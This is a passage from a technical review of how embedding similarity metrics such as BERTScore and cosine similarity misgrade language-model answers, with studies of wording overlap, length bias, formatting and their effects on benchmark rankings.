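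Newer studies haven't repeated the measurements of noun weight, but they have tested swapped roles. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) made small changes to English sentences, such as exchanging who acts and who is acted on. They checked whether encoders placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. All the encoders made some mistakes, and they detected swapped roles less reliably than added negations. Larger encoders built from text-generating models did no better than smaller ones. Some of the errors must come from the translations, which covered more than 275 languages, including many with little training data. The encoder in *Focus On Facts* (2026) was trained to keep facts and ignore style, but even it can give shared names more weight than errors in how they are related.

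### Making a point the grammatical centre

Rewriting an active sentence as a passive one shifts the focus without changing the facts. In *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested such rewrites and inverted sentences such as "The championship, the team has won." The average rank correlations between cosine similarities and ChatGPT's similarity ratings ranged from only 0.13 to 0.23 across 12 encoders.

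These correlations are weak evidence of how far the scores fell. If nearly every rewrite keeps the original meaning, nearly every pair should get the same high rating, so even a perfect encoder would have little variation in the ratings to match. The average cosine similarity between each sentence and its rewrite would have been more informative.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) gives a clearer comparison, but it examines the internal representations of text-generating models rather than encoders trained to compare texts. In those representations, sentences with the same grammar and opposite meanings were more similar than sentences with the same meaning and different grammar. People judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. If encoders behave the same way as these models, a correct answer in the passive could score lower than an active one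 with the roles reversed.

### Bold type, headings and lists

No published test seems to have scored the same answer against a reference answer both with and without bold type, headings or lists. Such a test would be easy to run. *perturber* (2026), a tool that alters texts while keeping their meaning, can already change list styles and remove Markdown, which marks bold with asterisks and headings with number signs.

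Models format their answers differently, so any effect of formatting on the score would be larger for some models than for others. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold and add headings, while Claude wrote many responses with neither. Those habits may have changed since.

Asterisks and number signs become tokens like any others. Two bold phrases in a 16-word answer add four markers, which could lower BERTScore's precision and shift a mean-pooled embedding. Nikolaev and Padó's results for exclamation marks suggest that an encoder trained to compare sentences would give such symbols less weight than plain BERT does.

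Tests of other surface changes give mixed results:

- **Capitals:** *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that changing the case of letters hurt searches with encoders that treat "apple" and "Apple" as different tokens, and hardly affected the others.
- **Spaces:** In *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), adding spaces around single words changed nothing in some encoders, but lowered text-embedding-3-large's correlation with human ratings by 0.17 on one test.
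- **Labels:** *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that removing the label "Author:" or moving the author's name earlier changed how much the name counted, by amounts that depended on the encoder and the language.
- **Lists:** *Syntactic Parallelism as Semantic Feature*, a self-published analysis, reports higher cosines between passages that share a list-like structure. It leaves for later the experiment that would separate structure from shared words.

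In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Stripping the formatting before scoring would help with both kinds of grader, unless formatting is part of the task, as it is in *ParseBench-2* (2026). That benchmark tests how well programs convert documents to text and counts lost headings and bold type as errors.

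### When burying the main point is a mistake

Emphasis can also be part of a correct answer in ordinary prose. Suppose a question asks for the main cause of the Vasa's sinking, and the reference answer says that the ship was top-heavy and a gust only set off the disaster. An answer with one clause about top-heaviness and three sentences about the wind could leave readers blaming the weather, even though every sentence is true. Advice can fail in the same way. If someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack, it is a bad answer to discuss indigestion for four paragraphs before recommending an ambulance.

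A lower score would be fair in these cases. But in the worked example, reversing the proportions gives 0.81 whether the question asked for the main cause or just for two facts. The reference may also spend more words on one fact only because that fact was harder to explain.

The amount of space an answer gives a cause is an unreliable sign of how much importance it assigns to that cause. An answer can state in six words that top-heaviness was the main cause, then describe the wind at length, and still rank the causes correctly. But "mainly because it was top-heavy and partly because of a gust" becomes wrong if the two causes are swapped, even though the words and the space for each cause stay the same. Nikolaev and Padó's results for swapped nouns suggest that an encoder would give the two versions nearly the same embedding. An embedding score could therefore penalise the correct answer that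 dwells on the wind and pass the incorrect one with the causes swapped. A benchmark meant to test whether answers identify the main cause would do better to record it as a separate fact and check for it.

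## Can a wrong answer score higher than a correct rewording?

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if it keeps more of the reference answer's wording. Changing a name, a number or a "not" makes an answer false but leaves nearly all of its words unchanged, while a correct rewording may share very few words with the reference.

### One large change or many small ones

Mean pooling makes this outcome likely. Suppose the reference answer has n words with vectors of length 1, and any two unrelated words have a cosine of c. A wrong answer replaces one word with an unrelated one. A correct rewording replaces every word with a synonym, which has a cosine of s with the word it replaces and c with the others. If context doesn't change the vectors, the scores are

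$$\text{wrong answer: } 1-\frac{1-c}{n\,[1+(n-1)c]} \qquad \text{rewording: } 1-\frac{1-s}{1+(n-1)c}$$

The wrong answer scores higher whenever n(1 − s) is greater than 1 − c. The left side is the total change over all the words of the rewording, and the right side is the change in the one wrong word. Many small, harmless changes can therefore lower the score more than a single change that makes the answer false.

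With c = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the 16-word Vasa answer scores 0.996 with one wrong word and 0.976 when correctly reworded. For the rewording to score higher, its synonyms would need an average cosine of about 0.97 with the original words.

Real encoders can do better than this, because a wrong word also changes the vectors of the words around it. Trained encoders also give nouns extra weight, so a wrong name can count for more than one word in sixteen. Only experiments can show whether this is enough to make a wrong answer score lower than a correct rewording.

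### FOF-Bench

In *Focus On Facts*, Maximus Adeola tests this with FOF-Bench, a set of 83,263 triplets of texts. Each triplet contains an original passage, a longer rewrite with the same facts, and a near-copy with one error. The originals average 116 words and come from sources such as part of an encyclopedia article, a scientific abstract or a short story. A language model wrote the other two texts. The error might be a wrong name or number, a swapped cause and effect, or two events in the wrong order.

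In one triplet, the original sentence describes calculations of how charged particles lose energy outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium and keeps the other 17 words. The rewrite keeps magnesium but lengthens the sentence to 39 words.

Adeola measured how often F2LLM-v2-80M, a small encoder with last-token pooling, placed a near-copy closer than a rewrite to the original. It did so in 99.58% of 8,327 test triplets. The near-copies had a mean cosine similarity of 0.992 with the originals, compared with 0.827 for the rewrites. If the originals were reference answers, any threshold low enough to accept the average rewrite would also accept the average near-copy.

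Rewrites scored worse the more they expanded the original. In the quarter of triplets with the least expansion (less than 3.56 times the original's length), the rewrite's cosine averaged 0.119 lower than the near-copy's. In the quarter with the most (at least 6.7 times), it averaged 0.217 lower. Length therefore explains part of the result, but even the least expanded rewrites scored well below the near-copies.

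### Training an encoder on facts

Adeola then trained the encoder on 66,610 other triplets to produce a new version, FOF-80M. Training used batches of 16 triplets, so each original A had 32 candidates: its own rewrite P, its own near-copy, and the 30 rewrites and near-copies of the other originals. With s for cosine similarity and D for each candidate in turn, the loss for one original is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(s(A,P)/\tau)}{\sum_{D}\exp(s(A,D)/\tau)}$$

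The fraction is the correct rewrite's share of the total weight, and training lowers the loss by raising that share. Dividing each cosine by τ, which was 0.05, magnifies small differences, so a candidate whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. At the original encoder's average cosines, the near-copy would get about 27 times as much weight as the rewrite, so training could lower the loss substantially by reducing the near-copy's cosine.

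Training raised the rewrites' mean cosine to 0.982 and lowered the near-copies' to 0.950. The difference shifted in the rewrite's favor in 98.5% of test triplets. The length penalty nearly vanished, as the rank correlation between a rewrite's relative length and its margin over the near-copy went from −0.535 to −0.057. But the correct rewrite was closer than the near-copy in only 29.37% of triplets.

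The rewrites were closer on average, despite losing seven times out of ten, because they won by large margins. For the mean margin to reach 0.033, the winning rewrites must have been ahead by at least 0.11 on average. FOF-80M may therefore detect some kinds of error well and others hardly at all. A breakdown by type of error would test this.

The training also made the encoder worse at other tasks.

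| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewrite closer than near-copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Mean cosine between versions of a text in different styles | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Nearest texts in a large collection that are versions of the same text | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy in classifying sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither | 71% | 53% |
| Rank correlation with expert ratings of summaries' factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |

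Adeola traces the last two declines mainly to omissions. Every correct rewrite in the training data kept all the facts of the original, so the encoder learned to treat missing facts as differences. Experts gave one summary of a football article full marks for consistency, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out details. A benchmark that used FOF-80M could penalise a model for answering only the question when the reference answer also gives background.

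Shared names could also hide errors. Another summary combined the names of Liverpool players and their manager with false claims about drug use. Experts gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency, but training raised its similarity to the article from 0.41 to 0.89.

Hoche and colleagues had more success with short factual answers. They had a language model change the key fact in 1,000 correct answers. One altered sentence, for example, credited *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. With an ordinary encoder, the mean cosine between the correct and incorrect versions was 0.91, far above the average of 0.362 between correct sentences and bare reference answers.

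Training on correct and incorrect answers reversed the order, to 0.45 and 0.574. These averages come from separate sets of pairs, so they don't show how often a correct answer beats a wrong one to the same question.

Hoche and colleagues also checked which words the trained encoder weighted most heavily. In 232 correct answers to trivia questions, the token with the largest weight was part of the expected answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. The wrong answers in training often repeated the correct ones' wording, so the encoder had to rely on the words that differed to tell them apart.

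This kind of training also does not always damage an encoder's other abilities. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder on generated examples of negation and hedging. The encoder then did significantly better on negation tests and about as well as before on general tests.

### How much of the failure comes from the test?

The comparison in FOF-Bench is deliberately hard. The rewrites average 574 words, about five times as long as the originals, while the near-copies are the same length as the originals. Adeola lists this length difference as a limitation and recommends adding wrong versions as long as the rewrites. Adeola also tested only one encoder and its trained version, and no human checked how often the language model made mistakes when writing the data.

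Some of the rewrites probably add claims. The one about magnesium calls the work "highly detailed" and the calculations "comprehensive", which the original does not. The instructions asked for rewrites 1.5 to 5 times as long as the originals, but a quarter of those in the test were at least 6.7 times as long. It is hard to make a text that much longer without adding claims. About 17% of the rewrites also exceeded the encoder's limit of 1,024 tokens, so the encoder never processed their endings.

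Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, offers a more general explanation for such extreme results. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a reversal and the original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a faithful restatement and the original shared about 6%. A test that compares reversals with restatements therefore measures wording and meaning together.

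Frias first ran this kind of test with nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, so every reversal scored higher than every restatement. The untrained encoder's AUROC on FOF-Bench was 0.007.

Frias then matched the faithful and unfaithful pairs on how much wording they shared, and AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high overlap with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can therefore reflect a reversal, but differences in wording usually have a larger effect. The evidence is limited because the study used only ten pairs in each category and one annotator.

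This weakens the case that F2LLM-v2-80M ignores facts, but the encoder's scores are no safer to use, because a benchmark can't control how much of the reference answer's wording each tested model uses. Frias also tried LlamaIndex's answer evaluator at its default threshold of 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in these constructed pairs, and accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

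Larger encoders have a similar problem with code. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) compared search queries with correct programs and with versions that contained a small, automatically inserted bug. The correct program scored lower than at least one buggy version for 66.8% of the 938 queries with Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and for 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The scores typically differed by only 0.002.

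These percentages may be no worse than guessing. If a query has two buggy versions and the encoder doesn't detect the bugs at all, the correct program will score below at least one of them two thirds of the time. With three buggy versions, this will happen three quarters of the time. The encoders probably barely detect bugs, rather than systematically scoring buggy programs higher.

### Earlier tests of BERTScore

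Researchers had tested BERTScore for such weaknesses years before FOF-Bench. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human-written translations and summaries by increasing amounts. A metric passed a test if its average score fell steadily as the damage increased. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including those that negated sentences or swapped names.

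This is compatible with the FOF-Bench result because the two tests differ. He and colleagues required only that an error lower the score, whereas FOF-Bench requires an error to lower it more than a correct rewording does. In the worked example, one wrong word lowers the Vasa answer's score from 1 to 0.996, which would pass the first test but fail the second.

BERTScore did fail to penalize summaries when He and colleagues cut off their ends. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough that F1 didn't. They suspect that different summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removed the words with the weakest matches. An answer could benefit in the same way by leaving out a fact that it would have worded differently from the reference. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall along with F1, or giving recall more weight.

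They also ran an automated search for word changes that BERTScore wouldn't penalise. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" in one translation raised its score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" in another raised it by 0.17%. The effect didn't hold in general when they applied such changes across the whole dataset, so the search shows only that BERTScore can miss a wrong number, not that it usually does.

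### Ordinary right and wrong answers

Most wrong answers are not near-copies of a reference answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve language models 2,576 medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options. They had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each free-text answer with the answer key. To check the judge, they computed the cosine similarity between each answer and the key with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder from Foland's tests.

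In another part of the study, the models saw only the options and tried to reconstruct the question, and the judge decided whether each reconstruction matched the original. The table compares the two tasks, each with 30,912 outputs. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, applied to accepted and rejected outputs.

| | Answers to questions | Reconstructed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the reference text | 3.4 words | 82 words |
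| Mean cosine if the judge accepted the output | 0.695 | 0.571 |
| Mean cosine if the judge rejected the output | 0.284 | 0.431 |
| AUC of cosine similarity | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| AUC of word overlap | 0.835 | 0.631 |

A randomly chosen accepted answer had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen rejected one 87% of the time. A language model labeled the answers as accepted or rejected. Its labels seem reliable, since an outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of the 50 they reviewed.

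Word overlap may explain the separation. Accepted answers contained 71% of the key's words on average and rejected ones only 21%, with rarer words weighted more heavily, so overlap alone did nearly as well as the embeddings. Wrong answers that name a different disease or drug usually use different words from the key, unlike the wrong answers in FOF-Bench.

The short answer keys also help separate wrong answers from correct rewordings. When the answer is a single word (n = 1), a wrong word changes all of it, and the formulas at the start of this section give 0.5 for the wrong word and 0.8 for the synonym. The two groups' scores were much closer for the reconstructed questions, which the encoder compared with 82-word originals. The task also differed, so length may not be the only cause.

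Comparisons with human labels support this. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had people mark four language models' answers to 300 factual questions, then tested automatic graders against those marks. LLM judges and embedding similarity tended to do best, but embedding similarity did well only at a suitable threshold. Choosing that threshold requires human labels, which many researchers don't collect. Of the 67 papers Ilia and Aziz surveyed on measuring language models' uncertainty, 11 used semantic similarity to decide whether answers were correct. Of the 61 that used any automatic grader, only 14 checked it against human judgments.

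### Which errors can the score detect?

An answer about something else usually gets a lower embedding score. Even F2LLM-v2-80M, which failed nearly every FOF-Bench triplet before training, placed a text closer to a restyled version of itself than to a different text in 99.87% of Adeola's comparisons. An answer about the wrong ship would probably score lower than a correct rewording about the Vasa.

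Wrong answers on the right topic are harder to detect, even when they don't copy the reference. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models about thousands of people, projects and other subjects. The prompt included a little context, such as a person's job and field, so a model with no other information could still invent a plausible biography. Embedding similarity gave these fluent inventions credit. Li and Shi used it only for diagnosis and scored the answers with an LLM judge.

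An answer that closely follows the reference but changes one detail poses the greatest risk. The two can match this closely when both repeat the question's wording or draw on the same source text. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. *BEACON* (2026), which trains a detector of false answers, labels a response correct if its cosine with any reference answer is above 0.85, and acknowledges that this can miss subtle factual errors. Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *RFCLLM*, use a threshold of 0.6, alongside an LLM judge, to grade answers about network protocols. In Hoche and colleagues' test, contradictory pairs averaged 0.91, which would pass both thresholds, while correct sentences averaged 0.362, which would fail both. Those cosines come from a different encoder, so the comparison is only rough.

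The size of a change in wording is a poor guide to its importance. Frias audited a working system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The system approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.961. These rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could have separated them. The system did worst on changed quantities and on "must" becoming "should". Benchmarks on drug doses, dates or legal duties would contain many errors of this kind.

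## Do these effects change how models rank?

If added length lowers scores, a model that writes longer answers than the others can rank lower on a benchmark even though its answers are just as correct. The ranking stays the same if length lowers every model's score by the same amount.

### When a bias changes the order

Write a model's average score as q + b. Here q is the average it would get if it presented its answers the way the reference answers do, and b is the average effect of its own length, emphasis and sentence order. Suppose model A is better than model B, so that q is higher for A. B still ranks higher if

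$$b_B - b_A > q_A - q_B$$

A shift in score that affects both models equally cancels out when they are compared. A difference in their writing habits matters most when the models are close in quality, because a smaller shift can then reverse their ranking.

The earlier example for one-sentence references shows how large the left side can be. A correct answer scored 1.00 alone and 0.87 with one added sentence, while an unrelated answer scored 0.30 alone and 0.35 with the added sentence. Suppose A answers 90% of the questions correctly but always adds a sentence of background, and B answers 80% correctly and adds nothing. If their wrong answers are unrelated to the references, A averages 0.82 and B averages 0.86. A would have to answer 98% correctly to match B. Real wrong answers are usually on topic and score higher than unrelated ones, which makes it even harder for accuracy to outweigh the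 added sentence.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) argue in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* that average scores rank systems fairly only if a given score corresponds to the same quality for every system. They tested this on 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems, using expert ratings and XCOMET, a neural network trained to score translations. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, where lower ratings mean worse errors. XCOMET overrated the worst system enough to rank it 12th instead of 15th.

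A system can also lose places because the metric overrates its competitors. XCOMET neither overrated nor underrated a system called Online-A by any meaningful amount, but Online-A fell from sixth place to eighth because XCOMET overrated two systems that the experts had placed just below it. The study doesn't trace these differences to length or any other habit.

### Five models in order of length

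In the AskReddit study by Krishnappa and colleagues, the models' ranking follows answer length exactly. They told five open-weight models, each with 7 to 10 billion parameters, to answer in under 50 words, but average answer length still ranged from 12 to 33 words. In the table, scores are percentages and BERTScore precision is rescaled.

| Model | Mean words | BERTScore precision | BERTScore precision, shuffled answers | Cosine similarity, all-mpnet-base-v2 |
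|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14 | 28.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4 | 12 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1 | 8.0 | 28.6 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 29.2 |

Precision falls steadily as answers get longer, as we would expect, since every unmatched token lowers it. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so it is unlikely to be chance that ranking them by precision gives the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest answers, although the last two models are nearly tied on both measures.

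To put the gaps between models on a common scale, Krishnappa and colleagues used Cohen's d. They subtracted one model's score from the other's on each question, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The largest gap in precision between two models was 0.63. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model with the higher average scores higher on about 74% of questions.

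They then estimated how much of this gap came from length. They pooled all 57,640 answers and fitted one straight line that predicts an answer's score from its word count. Subtracting the prediction from each score leaves a residual, the part the line doesn't explain. For example, if the line falls by 0.1 points per word, this adjustment raises an answer by one point relative to an answer ten words shorter. They used a single line for all the models because a separate line for each would give every model an average residual of zero and erase the differences between them.

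When residuals replaced the scores, the largest gap in precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09. With a gap of 0.09, the higher-scoring model would win on only about 54% of questions. The largest gap in BERTScore F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.11.

Part of the single line's slope comes from differences between the models, two of which wrote much shorter answers than the other three. If those two models were also better, correcting for length with this line would wrongly remove some of their advantage.

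The shuffled answers provide a check that needs no regression. Each is scored against replies to a different question, so it can't score well by being a good answer, yet the models rank in the same order. From Qwen to Llama, precision falls by 10.4 points for answers to the right question and by about 7.6 points for shuffled ones, so roughly three quarters of the spread remains when the answers have nothing to do with the replies. The two BERTScore columns use the best-matching reply to each question, while the cosine column averages over all the replies. Averaging precision over all the replies gives the same order, and the shuffled answers then reproduce nearly nine tenths of the spread. Other features of the models' writing, such as frequent use of common words, could contribute to the spread among shuffled answers, but answer quality can explain little of it.

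MoverScore, another embedding score in the study, measures how far the token vectors of one text would have to move to match those of the other. Its largest gap between models was 0.37 before the length correction and 0.34 after. Krishnappa and colleagues interpret this as a real difference between the models that doesn't depend on length. But the two terse models still came first, and with only five models, some other feature of a terse style could explain the gap.

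### What cosine similarity did with the same answers

Cosine similarity was better than BERTScore precision at separating answers to the right question from shuffled ones, with a d of about 2 compared with about 0.8. But it was worse at distinguishing between models. No two models differed by as much as 0.1, and Llama, which wrote the longest answers, had the highest average.

Dilution therefore didn't determine this ranking. The replies averaged 19 words, and even the wordiest model wrote less than twice that much. Each score was also averaged over dozens of varied replies, rather than based on similarity to a single short reference. The effect could be much larger on a benchmark with one-word reference answers.

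The cosine ranking wasn't stable either. Mistral had the lowest cosine of the five models when scores were averaged over all the replies to a question. When only the best-matching reply counted, Mistral had the highest, at 0.59, and Qwen had the lowest, at 0.56. There are good reasons to use either method, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

Krishnappa and colleagues suspect that the encoder's training explains both the strong separation from shuffled answers and the weak separation between models. The training gives texts on the same topic similar embeddings, so five relevant answers to one question end up with similar embeddings too. They didn't test this by comparing the encoder with one trained differently.

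The five models may be about equally good, a simpler explanation that the paper acknowledges. The study has no independent ranking of their quality, and no human rated the answers, so a small gap could mean either that cosine similarity misses real differences or that there are few to find.

Three LLM judges also scored the models on 1,000 of the questions. The largest gap between models was only 0.10 to 0.16 when the judges rated how well an answer reflected the community's replies, but 0.40 to 0.57 when they rated relevance to the question. The models with longer answers scored higher on relevance. BERTScore precision and the judges' relevance ratings therefore rank the same models in roughly opposite orders.

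That doesn't prove the judges were biased. Their instructions asked how "directly and completely" an answer addressed the question, and a one-word answer may really be less complete. Only one judge, Yi-1.5, gave higher relevance scores to longer answers in general, with a correlation of about 0.19.

### Thirty-nine models on German public-sector texts

Dalerci and colleagues compared a much wider range of models, 39 in all, for MÖVE, their benchmark for the German public sector. The overall score for summaries is the average of four measures: BERTScore, SemScore, the share of summaries written in German, and factual correctness. For factual correctness, GPT-4o mini breaks the model's summary and the reference summary into separate claims and checks each set against the other.

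BERTScore fell as summaries grew longer relative to their references (rank correlation −0.37), while factual correctness had about zero correlation with relative length. Dalerci and colleagues observed that GPT-4o mini reduced wordy summaries to about as many claims as short ones, which removed the filler before scoring.

This considerably changed the rank of some strong models. Mistral Large 3 came first on SemScore, factual correctness and the overall score, but 16th on BERTScore. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B came second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore. Dalerci and colleagues found such disagreements for only six models, whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the references. The other 33 ranked consistently on the two measures.

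Mistral Large 3 ranked first on SemScore, even though dilution should lower its score. One likely reason is that dilution is weaker when the reference is long, and the references averaged between 75 and 818 tokens in the four datasets. Dilution is also weaker when the added text stays on the same subject, as it does in a summary of one document.

The overall ranking weights the four measures equally, which limits the effect of any one of them. But the leading models have similar overall scores: Mistral Large 3 has 0.780, the next two models have 0.770, and the tenth has 0.755. Because BERTScore counts for a quarter of the total, a model that lost 0.04 on BERTScore through wordiness would lose 0.01 overall, which is the gap between first and second place. Losing 0.10 on BERTScore would equal the gap between first and tenth.

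The question-answering results don't show whether wordiness lowers a good model's rank because, as Dalerci and colleagues point out, no model in their sample was both wordy and good at answering questions. Longer answers had lower scores, but the wordiest models were also weak on every measure. SmolLM 1.7B, for example, wrote answers 52 times as long as the references.

### Length bias in tests of uncertainty methods

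Biased scores can also distort rankings of things other than models. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers compare methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its answers. The usual measure of a method's quality is AUROC, here the probability that the method gives a random correct answer lower uncertainty than a random incorrect one. To calculate it, researchers must label each answer correct or incorrect, and they often do this using BERTScore, cosine similarity or word overlap.

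These scorers make mistakes. Let t be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and n the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty method, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (t+n-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With t = 0.9 and n = 0.8, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better method still ranks higher. The ranking stays the same as long as t + n is greater than 1 and the test has enough answers.

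The formula fails if the scorer's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty method, such as length. A common method uses the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. This is the product of the token probabilities, so it usually shrinks as the answer grows. If the scorer also tends to mark long answers wrong, the method appears to detect errors even though both it and the scorer are partly measuring length.

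Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four question-answering datasets. The models had to answer each question in one brief but complete sentence. The probability of the whole answer had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the answer's length in tokens. The table gives the rank correlation with answer length for several scorers, along with their agreement with four people who labelled 450 answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The four people agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86.

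| Scorer | Correlation with length | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, threshold 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47–0.50 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |

The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the scorer. Two methods used the number of tokens or characters in an answer as its uncertainty. They were competitive when correctness was measured with embedding scores or word overlap, but came last when it was measured with an LLM judge or AlignScore. Someone relying on BERTScore could therefore conclude that answer length is a good way to detect false answers.

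Classifiers can also learn the bias from their training labels. Santilli and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. Predictions from the classifier trained on word-overlap labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with 0.0 for the one trained on an LLM judge's labels.

This study ranked uncertainty methods rather than language models, but scoring errors distort either kind of ranking when they correlate with how one of the ranked methods or models behaves.

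### Should length count?

Whether these changes in rank are errors depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure correctness, a true answer shouldn't lose marks for being longer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) provides evidence that true answers often do. Of the cases it analysed in which the usual metrics had failed, 61% involved answers that were merely more elaborate than the reference. Models that tend to explain their answers would lose most from this.

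But brevity can be part of the task. A civil servant who asks for a summary wants to read less, and a summary three times as long as expected has partly failed even if every claim in it is true. Dalerci and colleagues make this argument for keeping BERTScore alongside factual correctness, which measures whether a summary contains correct claims. In their view, correct claims are not enough to make a summary good.

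The models' instructions help to decide between these views. Krishnappa and colleagues asked for fewer than 50 words, and all five models averaged well below that. The prompt gave no reason to prefer 12 words to 33, so ranking the models by precision is hard to defend as a reward for following instructions. In MÖVE, the models were instructed to write brief summaries of Swiss court rulings and comprehensive overviews of European laws. The references averaged 75 tokens for the rulings and 818 for the laws. A length penalty is easier to justify for the rulings, although "brief" still doesn't specify a target of 75 tokens.

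*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) makes a related objection to penalising any departure from the reference's length. The penalty assumes that the reference's writer chose the ideal length, which the paper calls a fairly strong assumption.

Longer answers sometimes score higher because they are better, so using regression to remove the effect of length can also remove real differences in quality. Sun and colleagues had people rate summaries made from the opening sentences of news articles. As the maximum length rose from 50 to 110 words, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7, while verbosity ratings hardly changed.

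In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) show how the two effects can mix in BERTScore. They compared summaries of different lengths, controlling for the lengths of the article and the reference. Each ten-percentile increase in length raised BERTScore by about 0.3 points out of 100 on both news articles and how-to guides. When they shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the wrong reference, the same increase lowered BERTScore by 0.4 points on news and 1.1 on how-to guides. Longer summaries evidently matched more of the references' content, which outweighed the penalty for extra tokens. On Reddit posts, the same increase lowered BERTScore by about 1.1 points whether or not they shuffled the summaries.

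They also tested whether correcting for length improves a ranking. They ranked 14 summarisation systems by each of 14 metrics and compared the results with a human ranking of the systems' coherence. Correction raised agreement substantially for some metrics based on word or character overlap. For example, Kendall's tau for chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, rose from 0.34 to 0.62. For BERTScore, tau stayed at 0.27 with their method and fell slightly to 0.25 with linear regression. The best average results came from removing only a quarter of the estimated length effect with their method, or half with linear regression. This supports the view that some of the length effect reflects real quality, but the test used coherence, not correctness, and included only 14 systems.

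The correction by Krishnappa and colleagues removed the whole linear effect of length. Without human ratings of the five models, nobody can check whether the corrected order is more accurate. The shuffled answers make it likely that most of the original spread was spurious, but they don't show that the models are equally good.

### Leaderboards, pass rates and new versions

A biased score can still rank models correctly if they differ enough in quality. Aynetdinov and Akbik tested SemScore on 12 models and found a Kendall's tau of 0.879 between its ranking and the human one. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered only 4 of the 66 pairs of models differently. *PEDANTS* (2024), which proposes a low-compute method for grading short answers, calls the share of pairs in the right order the pairwise ranking accuracy. For SemScore in this test, it would be 94%.

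That average includes many easy pairs, such as a strong model and a much weaker one. People usually consult a leaderboard to choose between models near the top, where a small bias can reverse their order. A careful reader would trust a large gap between two models whose answers are similar in length, and treat a small gap between a terse model and a wordy one as inconclusive.

Correcting for length can also change rankings substantially. Sun and colleagues re-ranked 16 summarisation systems by dividing each system's word-overlap score by that of randomly chosen sentences of the same total length. One system that compressed the sentences it selected rose from 14th place to third. The original scores had favoured longer summaries because all the systems wrote fewer than 100 words, a range in which overlap with the references was still rising with length. Sun and colleagues found that cosine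 similarity between embeddings also rose with length up to about 100 words, so an embedding score could have disadvantaged short summaries in the same way.

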